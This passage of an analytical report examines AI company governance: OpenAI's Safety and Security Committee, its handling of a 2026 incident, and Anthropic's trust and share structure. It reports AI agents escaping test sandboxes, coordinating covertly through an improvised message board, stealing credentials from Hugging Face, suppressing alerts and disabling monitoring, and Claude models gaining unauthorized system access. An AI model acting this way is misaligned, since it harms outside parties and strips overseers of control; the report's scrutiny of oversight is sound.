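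A listing could strengthen oversight in some ways. A prospectus would probably have to describe the SSC's powers and how they might affect investors, which could reveal more about the contract than OpenAI has disclosed so far. A listing would also make it much easier for shareholders to sue the directors for failing to balance shareholders' interests with the public's. They would need to own $2 million of stock to bring such a case, instead of $25 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Both investors who want more safety and those who think the directors are sacrificing too much profit could use this right.

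Shareholders could also file proposals about AI risk after holding the stock for a year, if the SEC's rule survives. The Foundation's special shares let it control who becomes a director but do not give it a majority of the votes on other matters. Outside investors could therefore pass an advisory proposal at OpenAI that the Foundation opposed, whereas at Meta they cannot pass one without Zuckerberg's votes.

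## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee in practice

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release, and its chair has testified that the committee twice formally asked for a delay. But in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and attacked another company, and no public record shows that anyone had told the committee about the warning signs.

### From Altman's committee to an independent one

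OpenAI's board created the committee in May 2024, six months after it reinstated Altman. The committee's job was to make recommendations, and its members included Altman, D'Angelo and Seligman, according to Roth's *OpenAI has a new safety team*. As chief executive, Altman was therefore helping to judge his own company's safety practices. In June, Paul Nakasone, a retired general and former head of the National Security Agency, joined the board and the committee, according to Peters's *Former head of NSA joins OpenAI board*.

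In September 2024 OpenAI made the committee an independent oversight body with the power to delay releases, and Altman left it. Its members are all OpenAI directors. The Verge compared it to Meta's Oversight Board, which makes binding rulings on some of Meta's content decisions, but noted that no Meta directors sit on that board.

The committee's only certain current members are Zico Kolter, the chair, and Paul Christiano, who joined in September 2026. Longterm Wiki's *Paul Nakasone on Foundation board and Safety & Security Committee* and similar entries for D'Angelo and Seligman list all three as members in October 2025, but the announcement behind those entries clearly confirms only that they sat on the Foundation's board. If all three still serve on the committee and nobody else has joined, it would be independent of Altman's management team, but three of its five members would also sit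 on the board of the company they oversee.

### Two formal delays

Kolter testified in *Musk v. Altman* in May 2026. According to the transcript quoted in Not For Private Gain, he said there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee had also delayed models on many other occasions by asking for information before its final review. He said nobody had pushed back.

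This is good evidence that the committee changed what OpenAI did. SHARE had cited no comparable delay by the board committees that oversee AI at other companies. Kolter was under oath, though he was describing his own committee's work at a trial about whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its mission.

The informal delays show how a veto can produce information. Suppose OpenAI plans to release a model on June 1, and a week earlier the committee notices that the safety report has no results for one type of cyberattack. If the missing tests take two weeks, the release slips to the second week of June. The committee doesn't have to reject the release, because OpenAI can't go ahead without its review.

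Outsiders do not know which models the committee delayed, for how long, or why. A two-day wait for a missing document and a three-month wait to fix a dangerous flaw would both count as delays. Outsiders also do not know whether the formal delays came before or after the committee gained its contractual approval right in October 2025.

The lack of pushback from OpenAI's managers may mean that they respect the committee, or that it has asked only for delays they were willing to accept. Nobody has yet seen what happens when the committee insists on a delay they oppose.

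### The Hugging Face incident

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The models were running as agents, carrying out tasks with little human direction. OpenAI was testing their hacking skills in sandboxes, isolated environments meant to keep them off the internet.

About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate with one another, and roughly 700 of them took part in the attack, according to Not For Private Gain. They stole credentials and copied private code. Hugging Face thought the agents were looking for the answers to their test, and said the agents had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

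OpenAI's staff had several chances to notice the problem. The table draws on Not For Private Gain's account, which relies largely on OpenAI's own disclosures.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Agents on separate tasks exchanged messages on an improvised board | A team noticed but did not understand the significance |
| June 27 | Responders linked suspicious activity to the cybersecurity test | They advised that stopping the test "was not required" |
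| July 4 | Agents crashed an internal server | Staff repaired it, which also erased the message board, and resumed testing on July 7 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face publicly reported the attack | OpenAI then realized that its own models were responsible |

The June 27 advice is the hardest to defend, because by then staff had connected the suspicious activity to a test of hacking ability and could have paused the test with little disruption. OpenAI has also acknowledged that its monitors of models' written reasoning were not running on these tests.

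An OpenAI employee admitted that "related incidents have been happening for a while", so the staff had more than one odd event to consider. Such warnings were still less clear at the time than they look in hindsight, because a crashed server has many possible causes and a company that runs thousands of agents will see a lot of strange behavior.

About a week passed before OpenAI realized what its models had done. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI did not notice until well after the threat was over and the FBI knew about it. According to the Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI says it learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI's directors had learned about ChatGPT from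 Twitter in 2022, and this time even its managers were relying on outsiders.

### What the committee knew

OpenAI has said the SSC would oversee the investigation into the incident. It has not said whether anyone told the committee about the message board, the June 27 advice or earlier sandbox failures. Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, reports that by September Kolter had not commented publicly on the incidents and OpenAI had not answered TechCrunch's question about his view of its safety practices.

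The committee may have known and either agreed with the staff or failed to persuade them, but it seems more likely that nobody told it. Kolter has a right to the safety information the company gives its own directors, but managers who don't recognize a danger have no reason to brief directors on it.

It is also unclear how much a warning would have helped. Kolter, a professor of machine learning, might well have asked why supposedly isolated agents were exchanging messages, but OpenAI's own specialists had seen more of the evidence and let the test continue. Because OpenAI was still testing these models, the committee would also have had to rely on its less clearly defined pre-release powers.

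Evidence may still emerge. In August, a group of state attorneys general told OpenAI in the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) to preserve its records on how it oversaw model testing, including any internal recommendations for more human monitoring. Alabama's attorney general then opened an investigation. Similar records helped the pension funds that sued Alphabet's leaders.

### The release of Astra

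OpenAI's new model, Astra, was so good at hacking that the company paused some training and testing. On August 18 it announced that it would slow training while it added safeguards, and on August 28 it restarted its largest training run.

On September 1, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* that Astra was the first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. This meant that, with the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released it the same week, with stronger safeguards.

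Sizov reports that the SSC has the final say on releases, including Astra's. The committee therefore either approved the release or chose not to stop it, about six weeks after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. It may have had good reasons, since the new safeguards may have been strong and Astra may have been safer with customers than in a badly monitored test. But the committee has not published its reasons, so outsiders cannot tell how carefully it considered the release.

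OpenAI had also promised to publish risk assessments covering dangers such as loss of control. The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, said the company had not done so for its new models and may have broken California's AI safety law (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). If the watchdog is right, the committee let OpenAI release the models without first publishing those assessments.

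### Two safety frameworks

Two OpenAI documents set out how the company manages dangerous models. The Preparedness Framework, last updated in April 2025, is its main method for deciding whether a model is safe to release. In May 2026, OpenAI added a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with California's AI safety law, SB 53, and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act. Not For Private Gain calls the newer framework a "watered-down version" of the Preparedness Framework.

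| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| A model reaches a critical level of capability | OpenAI stops further development | No matching commitment |
| Outside testing | OpenAI works with third parties | OpenAI "may" seek outside input |
| Who judges whether safeguards are sufficient | The Safety Advisory Group, an internal body | No matching assignment |
| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covered | Mostly not covered |

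OpenAI can face penalties under SB 53 for breaking the weaker framework, so it is not surprising that the company promises less in it. OpenAI has not withdrawn the stronger framework, and the pause in some of Astra's training is some evidence that the Preparedness Framework still affects decisions.

The most serious difference between the two frameworks is how they treat internal models. The framework with penalties mostly does not cover unreleased models, which the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running on.

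OpenAI had promised to review its Preparedness Framework at least once a year and to update it before any model reached a critical level, because the framework did not yet specify safeguards for such models. OpenAI had not made that update when it designated Astra as critical. The framework also predates the restructuring, so it leaves out the SSC's power to require safeguards or stop a release. A manager who followed the framework closely could miss the point at which the committee had a right to intervene.

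### Part-time directors and the company's staff

The SSC's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. By September 2026 the Foundation had hired people to make grants and run its operations but had no chief executive.

Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization" and that the company is the part of OpenAI that does AI research and "ensures safety". The Foundation does not need to duplicate the company's research, but the agreements with the two states made a committee of the nonprofit responsible for checking the company's safety work, which also takes staff. The Foundation can require the company to provide staff, so the most likely explanation for any shortage is that the directors have not asked for more.

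The company has far more people than the committee. Kolter testified that about 200 worked on safety, in teams that handled guardrails, testing, alignment and investigations, according to Lopatto and Field. He also said other teams had taken over some of the research from two teams that OpenAI had closed. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the restructuring's first year, counts four team closures in about two years. The last was the Preparedness team, which Kolter had described in court weeks before the Hugging Face attack.

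A small committee could learn a lot from 200 specialists if they felt free to talk to it. In October 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just fired, wrote to the SSC that this freedom was disappearing. Two of the three had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they warned that the firings had made their former colleagues afraid to speak.

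They said they had acted within the norms of the time and had not leaked information to the press. Balesni had worked with outside groups on keeping models' reasoning readable, and said he had discussed this work with directors and senior executives. Wang had opened a sensitive email in an executive's account, by accident according to the letter, and reported it within minutes.

The three people giving this account are defending their own conduct, and OpenAI may have had legitimate reasons to dismiss them. Even if it did, their warning matters because employees who don't know why their colleagues lost their jobs may become more cautious. Encouragingly, if Balesni's account in the letter is accurate, at least one safety researcher could discuss his work with directors without waiting for a formal report.

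Overlapping board seats are a separate problem. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that are OpenAI customers. *OpenAI Report Card* points out that D'Angelo owns a stake in Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the restructuring. A director whose other investments depend on OpenAI's growth has one more reason to dislike delay, though neither interest gives a director a direct reason to approve an unsafe model.

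### The autumn deadlines

Christiano joined on September 9 as the second director who serves only the Foundation, about six weeks before OpenAI's deadline for naming one. He attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer, according to the OpenAI Foundation.

*OpenAI Report Card* dismisses the appointment as the bare minimum, since it brings the number of such directors to only two out of 11. That is fair as a count of votes, but a board that only wanted to satisfy the two states could have chosen someone much less likely to challenge the company than Christiano. He led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and has tested advanced models for the US government. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic, irreversible loss of control over AI at 4 percent within a year and 15 percent within three. He also wrote that the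 AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level.

OpenAI's first annual report on its mission was due by October 28, 2026, if the year runs from the completion of the restructuring. The company had not published it by September, and there is no sign that it had done so by early December. If the report is late, the delay matters more than most missed deadlines because the report is the obvious place to explain what the SSC has done.

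In September, Not For Private Gain assessed 20 of the restructuring terms. It judged OpenAI compliant with five and "presumed compliant" with eight, mostly because it had no public evidence of a violation. It considered three potentially violated: the duty to consider only the mission on safety matters, the duty to give the nonprofit enough resources, and the requirement that most company directors be independent. It left the other four undecided or partly met.

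The third complaint is the weakest. Altman is the only director who works for the company, and the agreements let the board decide which outside interests compromise a director's independence. The complaint about the mission is more serious, but the public evidence does not settle it. Staff who let the July tests continue may have been thinking about profit or the release schedule, or they may have misjudged the danger, which would not violate a rule about motives.

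### California's lawsuit

In May 2026 EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 labor, philanthropic and civic groups, urged Bonta to reconsider his agreement with OpenAI, according to Economic Security Project's *CA Attorney General Must Revisit His Deal with OpenAI* (2026). On November 16 Bonta sued the Foundation and the company under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws rather than under the agreement, which sets no fines. The unfair competition law allows a penalty of $2,500 per violation for each defendant.

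Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its precautions. In his complaint, he repeats Christiano's warning about an imminent loss of control word for word and attributes it to "current and former employees". Christiano is a member of the committee and sits on the board of the foundation against which Bonta is using the warning.

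According to Xinhua, Bonta says OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. He also accuses the company of answering his subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and a few dozen redacted messages. His office already had the right to meet OpenAI's senior managers every quarter. If his account is right, those meetings did not give him a full list of incidents, and he needed subpoenas to learn even the total.

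OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). This is partly true, since Anthropic's agents had also hacked into companies from supposedly secure environments (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks*). But OpenAI's incident was arguably the most serious, and other labs' failures do not explain why OpenAI's staff kept the test running.

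OpenAI also pointed to the detailed reports it had published and the safeguards it had added. After the attack, it promised more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring. In November it introduced Control Room, which it describes as a way to track and stop AI workloads (OpenAI's *Safety* newsroom), and announced that four outside groups would assess its models and safeguards from inside the company (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). These changes directly address July's failures. They should also help the committee, provided it receives the monitors' and assessors' findings.

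### When managers have to bring the committee information

All of the committee's known successes came before a release. At that stage OpenAI's managers have a strong reason to answer its questions, because they want its approval and gaps in the evidence delay them. They don't need its approval to start a test or to continue one after a server crashes, so if they misjudge the danger, the committee may not find out until after the damage is done.

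Two delays and one major failure are little evidence, and the committee may have done a great deal in private. But the pattern fits a committee that can block a release but has few ways of its own to learn what is happening beforehand. As companies spend longer using more powerful models internally before releasing them, a veto over releases will cover less of the risk.

Even honest managers may also know less in future. According to Boone, OpenAI reported in October 2026 that AI agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A month later its researchers found that more capable models are harder to supervise. If models have hidden a problem from managers, a right to see everything that managers tell directors is of little use.

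OpenAI could require the committee's approval before its riskiest tests, or require staff to report every loss of control to the committee within a day. Waiting for part-time directors to approve tests might delay useful security research for weeks, and most of the reports would probably concern minor events. But under a reporting rule, the incidents OpenAI has disclosed to California would have produced a little over 80 reports, which even one or two full-time employees could have read and sorted for the committee.

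## Anthropic's trust, founder share and stock market listing

The main power of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) is to elect four of the company's seven directors. Unlike OpenAI's safety committee, it cannot halt the release of a model. When Anthropic went public in November 2026, the trust kept its power to elect directors, but seven of the company's founders received a majority of the votes on most other matters. Investors who bought shares in the offering can ask for a vote on AI risk, but they cannot win it if most of the founders oppose them.

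### How the trust began

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation whose stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* calls this status a baseline. Shareholders still elect the directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation, so a director who gives up a lot of profit for the public's sake may lose the next election.

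Anthropic created a special class of shares, Class T, that lets a group of trustees elect directors. The trustees own no stock in the company, according to Anthropic (2026), so they have no investment that would gain from a rushed release. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original design, in which the trustees elected one of five directors. That number was to rise to two and then three as time passed or Anthropic raised enough money. The board later grew to seven seats, and since February 2026 the trust has had the right to elect four of the directors.

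Critics doubted early on that the trust could withstand opposition from shareholders. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that shareholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not shown that it could do anything shareholders disliked. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, also from AI Lab Watch, examined the company's founding document and concluded that most of the shareholders' power over the trust probably came from a separate, unpublished trust agreement.

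The trust agreement was still secret on October 22, 2026, when the Wall Street Journal reported on the trust's rules in an article that Bilanz republished in German as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026). Four days later, Anthropic filed for its listing and included the agreement among the exhibits, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Critics had been asking for more disclosure for at least two years, and Anthropic published the agreement once it wanted to sell stock to the public.

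### Five classes of stock

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the preliminary prospectus, sets out five classes of stock. Only Class A was for sale to the public.

| Class | Who holds it | Share of profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | Yes | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total |
| N | Mainly strategic partners, such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, unless the law requires them |
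| T | The trust (a single share) | No | Elects four of the seven directors |
| F | A company owned by seven founders (a single share) | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
| E | Employees other than the founders | No | Only on certain limited matters |

The seven founders are chief executive Dario Amodei, president Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Another co-founder, Ben Mann, is not in the group (Dina's *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (2026)). Reuters reported that Anthropic had modeled the arrangement on one at Palantir (Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026)).

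Each of Anthropic's seven founders owns about 240 million Class A shares, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Together they own 1.7 billion shares, or about 10 percent of the company. Anthropic also put 846.8 million shares, about 5 percent, into a charitable fund. Each founder has pledged to give away 80 percent of their stock. If they all did so today, they would own about 2 percent of Anthropic and still have a majority of the general vote.

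Class F is a single share, and the founders' majority does not shrink when they sell or donate their other stock or when Anthropic issues more. Mark Zuckerberg, by contrast, has to keep his ten-vote shares to retain control of Meta. At Anthropic, Dario Amodei also votes the shares of two charities, under agreements that the charities cannot revoke.

Amazon owns 14.6 percent of Anthropic and Google owns 13.4 percent, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). Both sell computing power to Anthropic and gain when Anthropic grows quickly, and Google also competes with it directly. Their Class N shares give them no vote on directors or shareholder proposals. Shares sold to an unaffiliated buyer generally become Class A and gain votes, but Class A's total share of the vote stays at 49.9 percent.

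### Electing a director

*Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post by loops (2026) on the forum LessWrong, reports that before the listing, ordinary shareholders elected Dario and Daniela Amodei to the board, a class of private investors elected Yasmin Razavi, and the trust chose the rest. Now a general vote fills the three seats that the trust does not, and the founders' share is enough to decide it. The listing therefore gave the founders control of the seat that the private investors had filled.

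The trust can elect and remove four of the seven directors, but it needs another party's approval to fill one of those four seats. It therefore controls only three seats on its own.

Jay Kreps, whom the trust had elected to Anthropic's board, resigned in May 2026, and the trust had not replaced him by early October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by others. Under the company's charter at the time, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest, so he would have made the decision if the board had split evenly over whether to release a model.

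The founders also have strong influence over what the board discusses. A board's chair and chief executive normally set its agenda, and at Anthropic they are the siblings Daniela and Dario Amodei. Directors chosen by the trust can raise subjects themselves, but only those they already know about.

### Passing a shareholder proposal

If investors proposed that Anthropic report on how it would respond to losing control of a model, the founders could defeat the proposal by voting no. Even if every Class A share were voted in favor, the proposal would get 49.9 percent and fail. Anthropic warned investors in its filing that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a shareholder vote. The trust could not change the result, because its share carries no vote on proposals.

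However, a majority of the seven founders decides how to vote the Class F share, which gives supporters of the report a chance that Meta's shareholders do not have. If four founders supported the report, it would pass even if most other investors opposed it. If no majority formed, the share's votes would generally split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. For example, if three founders opposed the proposal, two supported it and two were undecided, support from 60 percent of the Class A votes would be enough to pass it.

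Such a split is unlikely while the founders get along. There are seven of them, so at least one would also have to abstain. Otherwise one side would have at least four votes. But an investor who wants a report on AI risk can reasonably try to persuade individual founders, several of whom have spent years working on safety.

New public investors must also wait before filing shareholder proposals. Under the SEC's current rule, someone who bought $25,000 of stock at the offering price of $83, or about 300 shares, must hold it until November 2027. Class N holders cannot file because the rule requires voting stock. A proposal that shareholders had already voted on twice would need at least 30 percent of the Class A votes to be sure of returning if the founders opposed it. Any proposal that passed would normally be advisory.

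### Changing or removing the trust

Delaware law makes it difficult to weaken the trust by amending Anthropic's certificate of incorporation, which gives Class T its power over the board. The board has to propose an amendment before shareholders can vote on it, so a majority elected by the trust could refuse to propose one. A class of shares generally also gets a separate vote on an amendment that would damage its special rights. The certificate in force in September 2026 gave other shareholders no way to overrule the trust, according to loops. It allowed Class T to become ordinary stock only with the consent of the trust and of large majorities of several classes.

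The other route is through the trust agreement. Under an earlier rule, holders of 85 percent of the voting power could reportedly remove the trust. If that rule applied to today's general vote, the founders would need about 70 percent of the Class A votes as well as their special share, and outside investors could not remove the trust without the founders.

The prospectus appears to give that power to others. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the document, the AI writer Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. This fits the purpose of Class E, which Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, describes as a vote on specified protections. Reuters had reported in September that employees would have a tie-breaking vote on some issues.

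If Mowshowitz is right, the trust is now much safer from investors than AI Lab Watch feared, but less safe from the people who run Anthropic. Founders who wanted to remove it would now have to convince their own staff, rather than the outsiders whose support they needed under the 85 percent rule.

Staff may be a real check on Anthropic, because many join for its stated mission and they see more of what happens inside the company than any fund manager does. OpenAI gives a reason for doubt, since its employees forced the board to take back Sam Altman in 2023 even though they had no formal vote. In a similar conflict between Anthropic's trust and its chief executive, employees could have a formal vote.

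An employee who joins a competitor also loses the Class E stock. This sensibly keeps rivals' staff from voting on Anthropic's affairs, but it takes the vote away from someone who resigns over safety and joins another AI company, while less worried colleagues keep theirs.

The trust has five trustee positions, one of which was empty when Anthropic filed its final prospectus. The trustees choose new trustees by majority vote after notifying the board's nominating and governance committee. Terms last one year and the trustees can renew them indefinitely, so a majority could let a dissenting colleague's term run out, whether that colleague wanted to be tougher on Anthropic or more lenient.

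Class F disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in the founders' company for 90 days. Class A holders would then elect three directors and decide on shareholder proposals. The trust's share doesn't expire, so the trust would still elect the other four directors. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic at that point.

### What a controlled company can skip

The founders' share makes Anthropic a controlled company under the rules of Nasdaq, where its stock trades. Nasdaq does not require controlled companies to have a majority of independent directors, or to leave executive pay and board nominations to independent directors, but they still need an independent audit committee.

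The exemption is odd for Anthropic, because its founders cannot elect most of the board. As long as the trust keeps choosing outsiders, the board could meet the normal standard anyway. The exemption matters more for the committees, because it would let a founder sit on the nominating and governance committee, which learns in advance whom the trustees plan to appoint. The committee cannot veto an appointment, but the notice gives management time to object.

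Going public also made it much easier for shareholders to sue Anthropic's directors for failing to balance profit with the public benefit. Before the listing, a shareholder needed $19.3 billion of stock to sue, based on the company's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion. The requirement is now $2 million, or about 22,500 shares at the November 20 closing price. Partners with non-voting shares could use this right too, since the requirement is based on stock owned rather than votes.

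Delaware's lenient standard for board decisions would protect the directors in court, but the founders' votes would not. A shareholder would have a much better case if the board had never considered a danger than if it had considered the danger and released the model anyway.

### Directors the trust has chosen

The trust has elected four directors, none of them an AI safety researcher.

| Director | Background | Joined the board |
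|---|---|---|
| Jay Kreps | Co-founder of the data software company Confluent | 2024 (left in May 2026) |
| Reed Hastings | Co-founder of Netflix | 2025 |
| Chris Liddell | Former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors | February 2026 |
| Vas Narasimhan | Chief executive of the drug company Novartis | April 2026 |

Narasimhan's arrival gave directors chosen by the trust their first majority, four to three, which lasted about a month until Kreps resigned. For most of the trust's existence, the directors it chose could not have outvoted the others. This was planned in the early years, because Anthropic designed the trust's power to grow gradually. But the original schedule does not explain why Kreps's seat was still empty five months after the resignation, while Anthropic was preparing for one of the largest stock offerings in history.

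Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan have all helped run very large organizations, useful experience for supervising a company growing as fast as Anthropic was. Narasimhan also comes from an industry that must test its products for safety before selling them. But these directors would have to rely on Anthropic's staff or outside experts to tell them whether a model was dangerous.

### Advice and advance notice

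Anthropic told investors that the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. The trustees elect directors, give advice, and have a right to advance notice of certain actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model to someone else or the sale of a majority of the company's shares. They reportedly also learn about major launches in advance.

Suppose Anthropic tells the trustees that it will release a model in three weeks, and the trustees think its safeguards are too weak. They can tell management and, if management disagrees, go to the four directors they elected, who could vote to delay the release. If those directors also disagree, the trust could replace them, but finding new directors within three weeks would be hard, and the founders and employees might respond by overruling the trust.

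Advice can still work without any of this. The trustees reportedly encouraged Anthropic to limit its release of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking skills, which it did. This is the best available sign that the trust has influenced a decision about a dangerous model. It is weaker evidence than Zico Kolter's testimony about two formal delays at OpenAI, because Anthropic had strong reasons of its own to be careful with that model, and the trustees may have merely agreed with its existing plans.

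A right to advance notice also covers only what the company plans to do. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. The trustees would not have learned of these incidents from notice of launches and transfers. Anthropic said it planned to work with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, on an independent review.

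The trustees have a regular chance to speak publicly. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) ends with a commentary by the trust, and the company plans to publish a report every year, which is more than Delaware law requires. A trustee who thought Anthropic was neglecting its mission could use the commentary to tell investors and employees, which might be more effective than threatening to replace directors.

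### Dropping the promise to pause alone

Since 2023, Anthropic has had a Responsible Scaling Policy, a published set of rules for developing more capable models. The policy originally committed the company to pause if a model's abilities got ahead of its safeguards, whatever other developers did. Anthropic dropped its unilateral pause commitments in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the less careful ones would set the pace and the world could be less safe.

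Mowshowitz found the same position in the prospectus eight months later. Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company, but it would slow the development of advanced AI only as part of an industry-wide effort. It also told investors that its business would fall behind if it failed at "closing the loop", which Mowshowitz explains as using AI to build better AI.

The argument has some force, especially when several companies have models of similar ability. A pause by one of them might delay a dangerous capability by only a few months. But every developer can make the same argument, and if they all accept it, nobody pauses. It also makes the trust's job harder. Under the old commitment, crossing a threshold would have forced the company to consider stopping, and the trustees could have compared managers' actions with a written promise. Without that commitment, someone has to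 raise the question of stopping and then win an argument about competitors.

The policy required the board to consult the trust before making changes, but the board could overrule the trustees' objections. There is no clear public evidence of whether the trustees supported the change, opposed it or had little to do with it. Narasimhan had not yet joined the board, so the directors they had elected held at most three of the six filled seats and could not have blocked the change by themselves.

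This was the most important change to Anthropic's safety commitments since the trust began, but the public record does not show whether the trust, the company's main independent check, affected the decision. The directors and trustees may all have agreed that the old promise was a mistake.

### The case for insulation from investors

The founders' share was meant to protect them from outside shareholder pressure, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. The trust alone could not fully protect them. Hostile investors could have taken the three board seats elected by general vote and used them to campaign against safety spending. They could also have won advisory votes demanding faster releases, which directors might have found hard to ignore. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*,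 expected the listing to put increasing pressure on the company's structure.

Without the founders' share, Dario Amodei would have had little protection of his own, because he reportedly owned only about 2 percent of the company in August 2026 (Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO*, 2026). Anthropic also warns investors in its filing of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and explains that Class A holders will have little say, so those who want a meaningful vote can buy a different stock.

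Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter that should reassure investors. Technology companies that have gone public since 1980 with more than one class of stock beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. The figures measure returns, not safety, and they don't show that founder control caused the difference. The most promising companies may be the ones whose founders can demand extra votes.

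Voting control still leaves the founders constrained by Anthropic's commitments to its suppliers, which the company must pay even if it delays a model. Anthropic has promised to spend roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all of it on computing power and infrastructure. Of this, $70.7 billion is due in the 12 months after September 2026, slightly more than the company would earn in a year at its third-quarter rate of $16.8 billion a quarter.

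Some of Anthropic's financing also depends on growth. Google can tie part of its funding to revenue targets, which Anthropic has blacked out in the published contract. Broadcom, which supplies chips, accepts notes in place of rent and charges 9 percent interest on them, or 13 percent on notes issued during a breach of the agreement. Zinner points out that the existence of these rights is not evidence that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic. But a supplier can still make it expensive for Anthropic to be cautious, even without a vote.

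Anthropic had enough money to be somewhat cautious. It expected to keep about $117 billion from the offering and a private sale to seven partners, and by Mowshowitz's count it already had $131 billion on hand. Together, these sums would cover the coming year's commitments more than three times over. If the founders wanted to hold back a model for three months, neither shareholders nor a lack of cash would stop them, but their own judgment about competitors might, as it did in February.

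### Who checks the founders

Critics accept that the founders may use their power well, but object that the trust was supposed to be a safeguard in case they don't. If the founders and employees can overrule the trust, it is most secure when it agrees with them. Public investors would lose money if a reckless release led to a disaster, but they have no way to defend the trust if the founders and employees try to overrule it.

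Some kind of override is reasonable because the trustees choose their own successors and answer to no electorate. Without one, a trust that became careless or wanted to use Anthropic for its own political ends would be very hard to correct. But an override would be more convincing if it required the consent of someone outside the company. Large investors had that role under the 85 percent rule, though their interest was mainly financial. California's attorney general has a related role at OpenAI.

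The other objection is about expertise. Anthropic's prospectus describes the trustees as people with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. In late October 2026 there were four:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, heads the Clinton Health Access Initiative and previously helped to manage GiveWell, which evaluates charities.
- Richard Fontaine leads a national security think tank, the Center for a New American Security.
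- Ben Bernanke chaired the Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis.
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, belongs to a group of scientists who advise the US government on national security.

The current trustees cover national security, economic policy and charitable work very well, but none is known mainly for AI safety research. Mowshowitz concluded that the trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Paul Christiano, who is known mainly for such research, was one of the original trustees in 2023 and now sits on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee.

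Managers who know far more about AI than the trustees and the directors those trustees elect can easily persuade both groups, even unintentionally, that a risk is acceptable. The trustees' defenders could reply that the trustees' job is to choose good directors, which takes judgment about people more than knowledge of machine learning. Stubbs can probably follow a technical argument, and Bernanke has seen what happens when institutions overlook a growing danger. But the defenders' argument is weaker because the trust has not used its seats to put an AI safety expert on the board.

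## xAI and SpaceX: benefit status, merger and Texas company law

xAI, the company that Elon Musk founded in 2023 to compete with OpenAI, began as a benefit corporation but gave up that status the next year. It is now part of SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, which has an ordinary for-profit purpose and no trust or nonprofit above it. Musk has more than four-fifths of the votes, and SpaceX has adopted two Texas laws that make it harder for other shareholders to file proposals or sue.

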